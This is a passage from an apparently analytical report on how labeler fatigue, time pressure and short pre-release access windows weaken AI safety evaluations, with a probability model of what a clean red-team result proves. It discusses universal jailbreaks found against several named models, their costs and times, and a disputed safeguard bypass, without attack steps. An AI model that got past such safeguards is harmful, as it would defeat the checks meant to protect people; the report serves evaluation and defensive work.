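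The order of items matters as well as the number a person has rated. Beck found that people rated a tweet as less hateful when it followed a more hateful one. At Bing, the first rating in a session had the opposite effect. When a rater began with "perfect", later "perfect" ratings were 47% more common than usual, and when the first rating was "bad", later "bad" ratings were 9% more common. So an alarming output can make the next one look milder, or it can lead the labeler to rate more harshly for the rest of the session. Nobody can predict which will happen in a particular labeling task. Giving each labeler a different random order at least keeps these effects from falling on the same items every time.

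### Does labeling have to get worse?

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes a South African project that at first looks like strong evidence that long sessions make labelers less reliable. Three students labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to judge. After a small training batch, they worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets. On a scale where 0 is the agreement random labeling would produce and 100 is perfect agreement, their score fell from 92 in the first full batch to 60 in the last. Any two of the students gave the same label to about 94% of the tweets at first and about 68% at the end.

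Abdulmumin and colleagues also saw signs of what they call autopilot. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, and the average length of these runs rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. They also became faster, but the timing doesn't match the drop in agreement. Their speed increased most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most after their speed had leveled off.

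Long sessions are an unlikely cause. The students spread the final batch of 500 tweets over a month. At the pace they had reached by then, just under nine seconds a tweet, the batch would take about 75 minutes in total, which is unlikely to have worn them out. They may have been bored with the project, or distracted by the tests and assignment deadlines that fell during the later batches.

The runs are also weak evidence. Randomly ordered labels in the same proportions as the final dataset would produce runs averaging about 1.6. A batch with more negative tweets than usual, perhaps collected during a political row, would have longer runs even if the student considered every tweet carefully.

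The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labeled a tweet. Agreement was 98 when all three labeled it within a minute and 65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have a similar state of mind and similar ideas about borderline cases. They recommend narrower time windows for each batch.

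The early agreement may have been high because the students were sitting in the same room and talked. They were supposed to work independently and couldn't see each other's labels. But for 901 tweets, all three gave their label within the same minute, so they must have been moving through the list almost together. Near-perfect agreement is also surprising in a task where the line between a neutral and a negative tweet is so blurred. If the students did talk, the early figures were too high, and the later ones show how much three people agree when they work alone. The published data don't show whether they did. A team that sees agreement fall should find out how people were working when it was high before deciding that something has since gone wrong.

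People also disagree with themselves. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* describes an experiment in which people labeled hate speech on more than one occasion and agreed with their own earlier labels significantly less than users of such labels tend to assume. Some of the disagreement between students who labeled a tweet three weeks apart may therefore come from ordinary changes of mind.

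*Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring time on task. It uses about a million answers from 94 professional labelers, who looked at pictures from street scenes and answered questions such as whether the object shown was a human being. At least five people answered each question. The researchers counted an answer as dissenting if it differed from the majority's or was "can't solve", and compared the rate of dissent with how long the person had been working without a ten-minute gap.

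People dissented less as they settled into a session, then more as it went on. Based on the study's coefficients, dissent was lowest after about 1.6 hours and returned to its starting level after a little over three. In most of the dataset, half of the sessions lasted 41 minutes or less, so the typical session ended well before dissent began to rise. In a smaller second dataset, with 18 labelers, time on task had no significant effect once the researchers allowed for differences between people and between pictures.

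Liao and colleagues attribute the later rise to fatigue within the shift, which is a reasonable guess. But time on task helped very little in predicting who would dissent, while the particular picture and person helped much more. A team with a limited budget would probably gain more from finding its ambiguous items and weaker labelers than from limiting everyone's session length. Dissent is also an imperfect measure of error, because in safety work the one person who objects may be the only one who noticed the problem.

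*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) most directly challenges the idea that quality must decline. It followed thousands of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, for three to nine months. The workers described pictures, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other people's answers. The study focused on those who completed at least 100 tasks, or five to seven hours of work. The busiest 1% of those describing pictures worked the equivalent of 45 eight-hour days.

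| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describing pictures | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Hata and colleagues found that workers' accuracy hardly changed over the project, and the people checking answers became about 25% faster. A worker's first five tasks predicted their final accuracy to within 3.4 percentage points on average. In a separate experiment with 1,134 workers, the researchers varied the accuracy required for work to be accepted. Workers were right about 94% of the time whether the requirement was 70% or 96%. Those who fell short of the higher requirement tended to leave rather than improve.

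So months of repetitive work don't inevitably make a labeler's work worse. The study is weaker evidence about a single long day, because it ordered each person's work by how far they were through their whole time on the project, which mixes the first and last hours of every session. Its workers could also stop whenever they were tired, as the mammography experts could, and people whose work was getting worse may have left before they reached 100 tasks. A salaried evaluator three days before a release can neither stop when tired nor leave the project.

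The paper also found that the workers' descriptions stayed correct but became more alike, a result that deserves more attention from safety teams. The share of distinct word pairs fell from 82.4% to 78.4% in the descriptions, and from 60.7% to 54.0% in the questions. Up to 7% of workers eventually wrote phrases general enough to fit almost any picture. A check of accuracy alone would have missed this because every phrase was true.

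### Which tasks are likely to suffer

Long sessions are riskiest for people who watch a model in real time, such as those who follow an agent as it works and must stop it before it does damage. The crucial action may take a second, and the watcher can't slow the agent down, so they are in much the same position as Mackworth's observers. Automation makes this worse by leaving the person with little to do. To wear down the vigilance of professional air traffic controllers with a realistic task, Sebastiani and colleagues had them supervise a mostly automated system for 45 minutes. Where it is safe to let the run finish, evaluators can instead record it and read it afterward at their own speed.

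Labelers who can't control their pace are probably the next most at risk. The airport screeners showed signs of decline only when the bags came quickly, and a queue that shows a new output every few seconds may have the same effect. Vague rubrics create a different risk. Each labeler has to decide what counts as "somewhat harmful", and that threshold can shift over an afternoon. Judgments about whether a reply contains a working password are much less likely to drift.

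For people who read finished transcripts at their own pace and stop when they need to, the rarity of failures is a bigger problem than the length of the session. As the hours pass, they will probably read faster, flag less, and miss a few more failures. But this forecast relies heavily on evidence from mammography, where experts each read at least 5,000 women's images a year, and a new evaluator reading transcripts from an unfamiliar model lacks that practice.

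If red-teamers behave like the workers who described pictures, they will keep writing competent attacks late in the day, but those attacks will increasingly resemble ones they have already tried. A hit rate wouldn't capture this repetition. A log of 50 attempts may contain only a dozen different ideas, and the model's resistance to the other 38 attempts is little evidence of whether a new idea would have worked.

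## How time pressure changes review and labeling

The experts in the English mammography trial spent about a minute on each woman's images, but they could take longer over a difficult case. Reviewers with a deadline are less free to do that, because every extra minute they spend on a puzzling transcript leaves less time for the others.

Up to a point, people who take longer make fewer mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. When people search under time pressure, the extra mistakes tend to be misses. Someone looking for a knife in a bag can stop as soon as they find it, so successful searches are usually short. To conclude that the bag is safe, they have to look everywhere or decide that they have looked enough. A time limit therefore mostly cuts off searches that haven't found anything yet, and people usually report those as "nothing found".

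A 3,000-word transcript takes twelve minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The five people who shared 10,000 transcripts in the earlier example had 72 seconds for each, enough to read 300 words, or a tenth of a transcript that long. Suppose each failure shows in a single line that could be anywhere in the transcript, and a reviewer who reads that line recognizes the failure 90% of the time. A reviewer who reads a tenth of each transcript will then catch 9% of the failures. Real reviewers would do better because they know where failures usually appear and can search for suspicious commands, but this helps mainly with the kinds of failure they already expect.

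### Five seconds or ten

*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) measured the errors that time pressure causes. Forty-five novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a weapon. One group had ten seconds per image and the other five. After a fifth of a second the image turned gray, and participants had to move a small window across it with the mouse to see one part at a time. This let the researchers record how much of each bag people searched.

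Participants who had ten seconds to judge a bag were right 90.4% of the time, and those who had five seconds were right 83.7% of the time. The published averages imply that misses rose from about 6% to about 15% of bags with a weapon, while false alarms rose from roughly 13.5% to 17.5% of safe bags. The hurried group was worse at telling dangerous bags from safe ones and also wanted more evidence before calling a bag dangerous.

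The rules of the experiment contributed to the misses, because they counted running out of time as calling the bag safe. One person in the five-second group never pressed the key for "safe" and let the time run out instead. A review queue has the same rule if it counts any transcript not flagged by the deadline as harmless.

People under time pressure moved the window about 30% faster, and when a bag held no weapon, they searched less of it before giving up. They also skipped some areas more than others. Rieger and colleagues had placed 70% of the weapons in the same quarter of the image, so participants could learn to look there first. With ten seconds, people found weapons equally well wherever they were, but with five, their accuracy was 4.8 percentage points lower for weapons outside that quarter. If reviewers of transcripts behave similarly, a deadline will reduce their accuracy most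 on failures that appear in unexpected places, and finding those is a large part of the reason for having people read transcripts.

Each participant also did half of the task with an automated aid that announced "threat" or "no threat" before the search began. The aid was right 85% of the time, and most of its errors were false alarms. Overall accuracy was lower with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%) because people raised more false alarms when they used it. They caught about 90% of the weapons either way. With the aid, they also searched less of the safe bags.

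The aid alone flagged 29 of every 30 weapons, so the participants must have overruled some of its correct warnings. It was 85% accurate, which was worse than the participants with ten seconds but slightly better than those with five. An aid that is worse than a careful reviewer may therefore be better than a rushed one, but the rushed participants showed no sign of relying on it more. In some earlier experiments with much tighter time limits, hurried people did rely more on an accurate aid, and this reduced the harm from time pressure.

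The participants were beginners who made each decision within seconds, and the small window made searching slower than normal. A nine-point drop in the hit rate is evidence that halving the time can substantially worsen detection, but it isn't an estimate of the effect on experienced people reading text.

### When running out of time means approval

Patent examiners have hours for each decision, yet they also seem to approve more applications when they have less time. An examiner at the US Patent Office spends 19 hours on average deciding, among other things, whether an invention is new and whether it would have been obvious to someone in the field. The office gives examiners less time per application as they are promoted. For an application in artificial intelligence, an examiner gets 45.1 hours in one of the junior grades and 23.4 in the most senior grade studied.

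In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Frakes and Wasserman followed about 9,000 examiners through their promotions, using more than a million applications. The examiners granted more patents after each promotion that cut their time per application. From the junior to the senior grade, their time roughly halved and their grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on how the researchers adjusted for experience. Overall, the office granted 68% of the applications in the data.

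Growing experience is an unlikely explanation, because grant rates jumped at promotion and eventually fell if an examiner stayed in the same grade. Promoted examiners did not receive better applications either, since supervisors assign applications mostly at random within a technical field. Reduced supervision after the last two promotions could make examiners more lenient, but grants also rose after the earlier promotions, when supervision stayed the same.

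Patent law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who can't state a proper ground for rejection, even for lack of time, has to grant the patent. Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most work because the examiner often has to combine several older documents to show that the new idea was an easy step.

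The extra approvals may not be errors, since the examiners might have been rejecting good applications when they had more time. Frakes and Wasserman had no list of correct decisions to check against, so they looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the standards are similar and the offices spend more on each application. After a promotion reduced the time examiners had, the inventions they approved were less likely to be approved by the other two offices. This suggests the additional patents were weaker than average, but it doesn't give a miss rate, because European and Japanese examiners also make mistakes.

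In an AI evaluation, a model may be approved by default if nobody objects in time. If the team instead counts unread transcripts as unreviewed, and clears a model only after someone has finished a specified amount of work, running out of time will lead to a delay or a narrower claim. A team can choose its rule before testing starts, and that choice partly determines whether hurried reviews err toward wrongly approving a model or wrongly holding it back.

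### Hurried readers and fast readers

In one experiment, researchers measured how fast five radiologists normally read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Each radiologist then read 12 scans at that pace and 12 of similar difficulty twice as fast. They made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and 16 of 60 at double speed, and four of the five did worse at the faster pace. The sample is so small that the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percentage points.

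Records of ordinary work don't show the same thing. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a study that compared reporting times for scans with and without discrepancies in their reports. For CT exams, the averages were 25.8 and 25.0 minutes, a difference that could easily be chance. But with only 27 CT exams and standard deviations over 15 minutes, the study couldn't rule out a difference of several minutes. Difficult scans also take longer and probably produce more errors, which would hide the effect of hurrying, because a radiologist who spends 25 minutes on a scan that needed 40 has hurried even though the recorded time is about average.

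This evidence is still limited. In Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, the radiology experts Muroff and Berlin note that many papers on the question involve few radiologists and few scans. They add that slower radiologists often say they are slower because they are more careful, which suggests that faster colleagues are careless. Faster readers may just be more practiced, like the Mechanical Turk workers who sped up without losing accuracy.

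A team lead should worry more about a reviewer who suddenly reads twice as fast as usual than about one who has always been quick. Logged reading times are a poor way to spot sleepiness, but they can reveal this kind of haste if the lead compares each reviewer's pace with their own normal pace on similar transcripts.

Labelers may not need extra time on every item. In *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Quick and Careful Labeling Styles*, Chang, Yang and Igarashi had 24 people, most of them new to labeling, sort images into ten categories. Half had a five-second timer to encourage quick answers, but they could take longer. The other half had no time limit and were told to be careful.

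| Images | Correct with timer | Correct without limit | Time per 100 images, with timer | Time per 100 images, without limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (easy) | 97.6% | 97.6% | 4 min 23 s | 4 min 42 s |
| Clothing (moderately hard) | 72.1% | 76.8% | 5 min 6 s | 6 min 58 s |
| Old Japanese handwriting (very hard) | 58.1% | 60.1% | 5 min 37 s | 10 min 13 s |

Only the difference for clothing was statistically significant. More time didn't help people with digits they recognized at once. On the old handwriting, they took almost twice as long for a gain that could be due to chance, presumably because they lacked the knowledge to read it. If safety labels follow the same pattern, extra minutes will help most with difficult outputs that the labeler has the knowledge to judge, while a chemistry question the labeler doesn't understand will need a chemist.

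On the clothing images, the two groups were about equally accurate for the first 50. The careful group then improved from 73.7% to 80% on the second 50, while the hurried group got slightly worse. Having time to think may have helped people learn the boundaries between categories. If so, a tight limit would also prevent labelers from learning. With only 12 people per group, however, the difference could be due to chance. The careful group was also promised one and a half times the pay, so Chang and colleagues can't fully separate the effect of time from that of money.

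### Five minutes to check a question

Time pressure can affect an evaluation before any model takes the test. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents an exam of the same name, with 2,500 difficult academic questions for measuring the most capable AI models. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote the questions, and other experts reviewed them. Reviewers didn't have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes. This limit applied only to checking the reasoning, but it meant that the answers hardest to check could get into the exam without full verification.

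In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that FutureHouse used both human reviewers and AI, and released a smaller set of vetted questions. One disputed question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, but scientists have made only a few atoms of it, and it may not be a gas.

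The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, ran their own checks for a 2026 paper in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. They estimate that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, and 15.4% across the whole public exam. The 18% figure rises to 25%, close to FutureHouse's, if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed. But reviewers can be too quick to reject an answer as well as to accept one. In several cases, one reviewer confirmed an answer by finding a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed.

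These audits measured errors but can't show how many the five-minute rule caused, because no comparison group of reviewers had more time. Another likely cause is that the makers kept only questions that leading models got wrong. A question with a wrong official answer easily passes that filter, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. People made more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and about 13,000 got past the models and went to human reviewers. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong official answer and almost all of those passed the filter, about 2,100 of the 13,000 (16%) would have been faulty. So the reviewers may have been skipping detailed checks on a batch in which errors were unusually common.

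The exam's makers removed or corrected questions after each of two audits, offered rewards for reporting errors, and took out questions that a web search could easily answer. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they will keep updating.

In *HLE-Verified*, a team led by Alibaba (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then reviewed all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 without changes, repairing 1,143 and marking 689 as uncertain. The team also repaired ambiguous wording and notation errors, and classed a question as uncertain if nobody available could settle it, so more than 668 of the original answers may have been right. Two expert teams worked on the repairs independently, and other experts decided between their proposals.

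Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam than on the original. On questions whose wording or answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. Some of that gain may come from the method, since Zhai and colleagues partly relied on AI models' answers to decide what to fix. Still, the original exam probably made models look less capable than they were.

Errors in the official answers to a test of dangerous abilities would produce false reassurance. If 18% of the official answers to a biology test were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 82%. A company that set its danger threshold at 85% would then fail to flag that model, however carefully its staff read the results.

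### Days of access and hours of attention

Companies can also create time pressure by giving outside testers a model shortly before its release. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used an AI model to collect the documented testing periods and spot-checked the result. Most of the figures come from system cards (the reports that companies publish alongside their models), and others come from the testers' reports.

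| Model and release date | Outside tester | Documented time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks by METR's account |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
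| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organization | 8 days |

The list may not be typical, because companies often don't disclose how long testers had. Testers who get access a week before a launch may also have less than a week to test, since they need time to write up their findings. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop.

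The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls "at least 20 business days", or four working weeks, appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Only the GPT-5 evaluation came close. METR received its first version of that model four weeks before release and worked on it for three weeks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the 20 days in one place as a requirement, but the Code only calls them "appropriate".

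In July 2026, some testers told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they were still getting days of access instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and that connection limited how many requests they could make. A tester with a week of access may therefore be able to run tests for only part of that week.

These reports show haste, but none measures errors. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they usually lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. This is plausible, but they don't compare what the same team finds in three days and in twenty. They also acknowledge that longer access has drawbacks. The company has to supervise the testers for longer and may have to delay the release. It may also change the model so much in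 the meantime that the tested version no longer resembles the released one.

Days of access are also a poor measure of how much attention people gave the model. Ten people working eight-hour days for three days have 240 hours in total, while one person with 20 business days has 160. Charnock and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the number of staff stays the same, but companies and testers rarely publish enough to check this assumption. A useful report would list the hours people spent reading transcripts separately from the hours they spent setting up tests or waiting for them to finish.

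Reading all 10,000 transcripts in full at twelve minutes each would take 2,000 hours. That is full-time work for 12 or 13 people over 20 business days, or for about 83 people over three. With three days, most teams will have to read a sample, let software choose what people read, or skim. They could also work fourteen-hour days, but that would add lost sleep and long sessions to the time pressure.

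Hiring more people can't fully make up for a short schedule, because some of the work has to happen in sequence. If a reviewer notices the day before release that the model behaves oddly with a certain tool, extra readers won't help much, because someone has to design a new test and run it before there are new transcripts to read.

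## Judging what a red team's clean result is worth

Red-teamers have to invent each attack, so nobody can count the attacks that a rested team would have tried and a tired one didn't. Those untried attacks also leave no transcripts for anyone to check later. By contrast, a transcript reviewer who runs out of time can say how many transcripts are still unread, and if a tired reviewer misses a failure, a colleague can reread the transcript the next day.

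Later tests may not make up for the gap, because the AI Security Institute (AISI) does full expert red-teaming only in the last stage of testing, which can take several weeks.

### The chance of finding nothing

A simple probability model shows how much reassurance a clean result can give. Suppose a model has one weakness, and a red team needs *m* effective hours on average to find it. An effective hour is one in which a rested, competent person tries something new. If the team is equally likely to succeed in every effective hour, the chance that it has still not found the weakness shrinks by the same proportion each hour. After *T* effective hours, that chance is exp(−*T*/*m*), or about 2.718 raised to the power −*T*/*m*.

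The table applies this to a team that works for 40 hours. It assumes, for illustration, that fatigue halves the rate of discovery, so a tired team gets only 20 effective hours. The last two columns also assume that, before testing, there was a 50% chance that the model had the weakness.

| Average time to find the weakness | Finds nothing although it exists: rested | Finds nothing although it exists: tired | Weakness exists after a clean result: rested | Weakness exists after a clean result: tired |
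| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 hours | 2% | 14% | 2% | 12% |
| 40 hours | 37% | 61% | 27% | 38% |
| 400 hours | 90% | 95% | 48% | 49% |

To see where the 27% comes from, imagine 200 models, 100 of which have a weakness that takes 40 hours to find on average. A rested team reports a clean result for all 100 sound models and for about 37 of the weak ones, so 37 of its 137 clean results, or 27%, are wrong. A tired team reports 161 clean results, of which 61 are wrong.

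Fatigue makes little difference to the clean result in the bottom row, because 40 hours is far too short a search for a weakness that hard to find, even for a rested team. Fatigue matters most when the average is about 29 hours. A rested team then misses the weakness 25% of the time, and a tired team misses it 50% of the time.

By the same formula, a team must search for about three times the average discovery time to cut its chance of missing a weakness to 5%. For a weakness that takes 40 hours to find on average, that is 120 effective hours, or 240 hours of work for the tired team.

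### Where the model breaks down

Nobody knows the average discovery time in advance, and assuming a middle value can mislead. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a weakness exists and, if it does, it is equally likely to take an average of 10 or 400 effective hours to find. Forty effective hours without a finding lower the chance that it exists to 32%, mostly by ruling out the easy kind. Another 40 lower it only to 29%. A team that extrapolated from its first week would greatly overestimate how much a second clean week would reduce that chance.

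The assumption that every hour is equally likely to uncover an existing weakness is also doubtful. People usually try their best ideas first, and many then start to repeat themselves, as the Mechanical Turk workers did when they described pictures. If a team's ideas can uncover only 60% of the weaknesses a model might have, and the team finds those in 10 hours on average, the chance of a weakness after 40 clean hours is 29%, not the 2% in the table. After 400 clean hours it is still 29%. Fatigue may narrow people's range of ideas as well as slow them down, and overtime can't make up for a narrower range.

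Adding people helps only if they think differently or know different things. Five people who each search for eight hours provide 40 effective hours if they pursue separate ideas, but not if they all start with the same well-known attacks. Skill matters too. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 2,000 volunteers, including children, attacked leading models at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. A crowd like that can find problems that a small team of engineers would never think of, but its hours may add almost nothing to the search for a weakness that only a specialist could find.

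Red-teamers also have to notice when they have succeeded. A dangerous answer about chemistry can look much like a vague one, especially late at night. If a red-teamer fails to recognize one success in four, 40 hours of searching are worth only 30. For a weakness that takes 40 hours to find on average, this raises the chance of a false clean result from 37% to 47%.

Finally, starting from even odds that a model has a universal jailbreak may be much too optimistic. A universal jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards that works for a wide range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says that AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. If we start from a 95% chance that a model has one, and a rested team takes 40 hours to find it on average, a clean 40-hour search by that team lowers the chance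 only to 87%. The same search by a tired team lowers it only to 92%.

It makes more sense to ask how much effort a jailbreak would take than whether one exists, and a clean search sets a lower limit on that effort. If a team finds nothing in 40 effective hours, the average discovery time is probably above 13 hours, because with a shorter average the chance of finding nothing would have been below 5%. If the team was tired and got only 20 effective hours, the limit falls to about 7 hours.

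### How many hours safeguards withstand

AISI reports that its experts found universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The earlier system took them 10 minutes, because a publicly known attack worked. The later one took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

Each figure comes from one search, so neither is a good estimate of the average. Under the model above, a single seven-hour search is compatible with an average from about 2 to 280 hours. The difference between the systems is harder to attribute to luck. If both had been equally hard to break, the later one would have taken at least 40 times as long only about 2% of the time. However, AISI could choose which pair to publish, which weakens this evidence.

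Because stronger safeguards take longer to break, they may make a red team's results depend more on how tired the testers are. A tired expert can still apply a known attack in 10 minutes, but attention and inventiveness can fade during a search that takes a full working day.

A red team that spends hours testing a model for one kind of harm learns little about its resistance to others. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The speaker attributes the difference to companies' investment in protecting a few categories. AISI also found large differences between companies, and saw little progress in protecting open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

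Some testers now report what an attack cost instead of how many hours they spent on it. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Reporting the cost is more honest than calling a model secure, because readers can see where the search stopped.

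People can disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards in the month before its release on June 9. Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards. Anthropic confirmed that the technique worked but called it minor because weaker models could do the same things. As of June 30, nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker also claimed a jailbreak in the days after the launch, but Anthropic said it was not a real one.

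"No universal jailbreak found" and "safeguards bypassed within three days" can both be true of the same model. A team should therefore decide what counts as a finding before it starts. Otherwise, exhausted people will settle borderline cases on the last night, when they can go home sooner by calling a result minor. One starting point is Anthropic's proposed severity scale, which rates an attack by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into real harm, and how easily others could get hold of it.

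A clean result should also be dated, because later testing may find vulnerabilities that earlier testing missed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government red-teamers found vulnerabilities in the company's safeguards both before and after release. Automated testing can also find them, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes universal jailbreaks found through intensive automated red-teaming. Reports should list computer time separately from expert hours, because 1,000 hours of automated attacks and 40 hours of expert work probably test different ideas.

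### What the work does to red-teamers

Red-teamers may lose sleep over the work itself as well as the long hours. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red-teaming carries a psychological risk that reading harmful material doesn't. Content moderators look at what others have made, whereas red-teamers repeatedly have to think and speak like someone who wants to do harm, help create harmful material, and write it up.

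In interviews and press accounts that Pendse and colleagues cite, red-teamers described guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts, poor sleep and being constantly on edge. Some felt moral injury, the shame that can follow from acting against one's deeply held beliefs. Knowing that the other party is a machine may not fully protect them. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants who gave electric shocks to a character they knew wasn't real still showed physical signs of stress, though the effect was weaker when she communicated only by text.

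These accounts show that some red-teamers suffer, but not how many. Anthropic measured the well-being of people who red-teamed for it and found that they felt positive about their tasks. The difference may come from the content, the length of the work, or who chose to take part.

In the interviews, the better people were at red-teaming, the worse they felt about themselves. If the most successful attackers are also the most likely to lose sleep, hold back or quit, a team could report a clean result after losing much of its ability to find weaknesses, even though its headcount and hours haven't changed. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a team lead could watch for it.

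Insecure employment can make exhaustion harder to see, because a contractor who hopes for more work has an obvious reason not to mention sleeping badly. Gillespie and colleagues describe a workforce that includes salaried staff, outside vendors (often overseas), crowdworkers and volunteers. Some outside experts receive credits for using the model or job prospects instead of money. Salaried red-teamers have more security but may be unable to refuse an assignment. The essay draws on the team's related research rather than a survey of red-teamers, so it doesn't show how common each arrangement is. Many red-teamers also sign confidentiality agreements, which can make them reluctant to talk about the work even to a friend.

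Pendse and colleagues propose protections borrowed from other professions. After a performance, actors deliberately step out of character, which is called de-roling, and debrief by talking with others about how the role felt. Red-teamers could do both after a session, and could use a separate computer profile to keep hostile role-play apart from their other work. Conflict photographers learn to treat disturbing images like radiation, tracking their own reactions and limiting exposure when familiar warning signs appear. Managers vary social workers' caseloads, and the lead of a red team could similarly vary assignments. Regular breaks and a right to decline a subject without penalty would complement these measures.

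These protections could help or hinder red teams in finding weaknesses, and the effect is largely unmeasured. Varied assignments may bring fresh ideas, but they may also interrupt an expert who is close to a discovery. If every tester uses the right to decline testing for sexual abuse material, the model goes untested in that area, and the report has to include that. The time these protections take is a smaller concern. A half-hour debrief takes about 6% of an eight-hour day, so people would make up for the lost time if they found weaknesses 7% faster in the remaining hours. Even if they didn't, employers would still have good reason to protect their staff.

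### Keeping a log of the search

Red teams could make their clean results much easier to judge by keeping better records. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or use collections of adversarial prompts. They describe this work as open-ended and dependent on human judgment, and note that people rarely document the choices behind it. Practitioners' backgrounds also influenced whether they treated red-teaming as exploration or as sorting outputs into categories. Two teams that each report 40 hours of red-teaming may therefore have done quite different work.

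The following invented log covers a team that worked for 40 hours in total and found three minor problems but no universal jailbreak.

| Day | Hours worked | Hours by rested people | New approaches tried | New findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 8 | 8 | 11 | 2 |
| Tuesday | 8 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Wednesday | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Thursday | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Friday | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The team found nothing new after Tuesday, but it had also almost stopped trying new things, so the last two days are weak evidence about the model. Without the fourth column, a reader could think the team had found everything there was to find. If the last two days count as zero and tired hours count as half, the team did 22 effective hours of work. For a 40-hour weakness, the chance of a false clean result is then 58%, compared with the 37% a reader would calculate from the total hours.

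The weight of one half is a guess, so a team should publish the raw hours and let readers try other weights. It should also decide in advance what makes an approach new, because otherwise a reworded old attack can be counted as a new one. The public version needs only the number of approaches and the broad areas they covered, since a list of methods would help attackers. It should also name any areas that nobody tested, including any that testers declined to work on.

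To record who was rested, the team needs a definition that people can apply without judging their own alertness, such as at least seven hours of sleep the night before and no run of short nights in the past two weeks. People will report their sleep honestly only if nobody loses pay or future work over it. Someone who doesn't decide on contracts could collect the sleep records and pass on only the team's daily totals.

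## Measuring misses while the work goes on

A red team's log can show when people ran out of new ideas, but a reviewer's log doesn't show when the reviewer started missing failures, because the reviewer records each missed failure as a harmless transcript. In the example of 10,000 transcripts, the strained reviewer passed 9,458, and nothing in the records distinguishes the 15 that contained a failure from the other 9,443.

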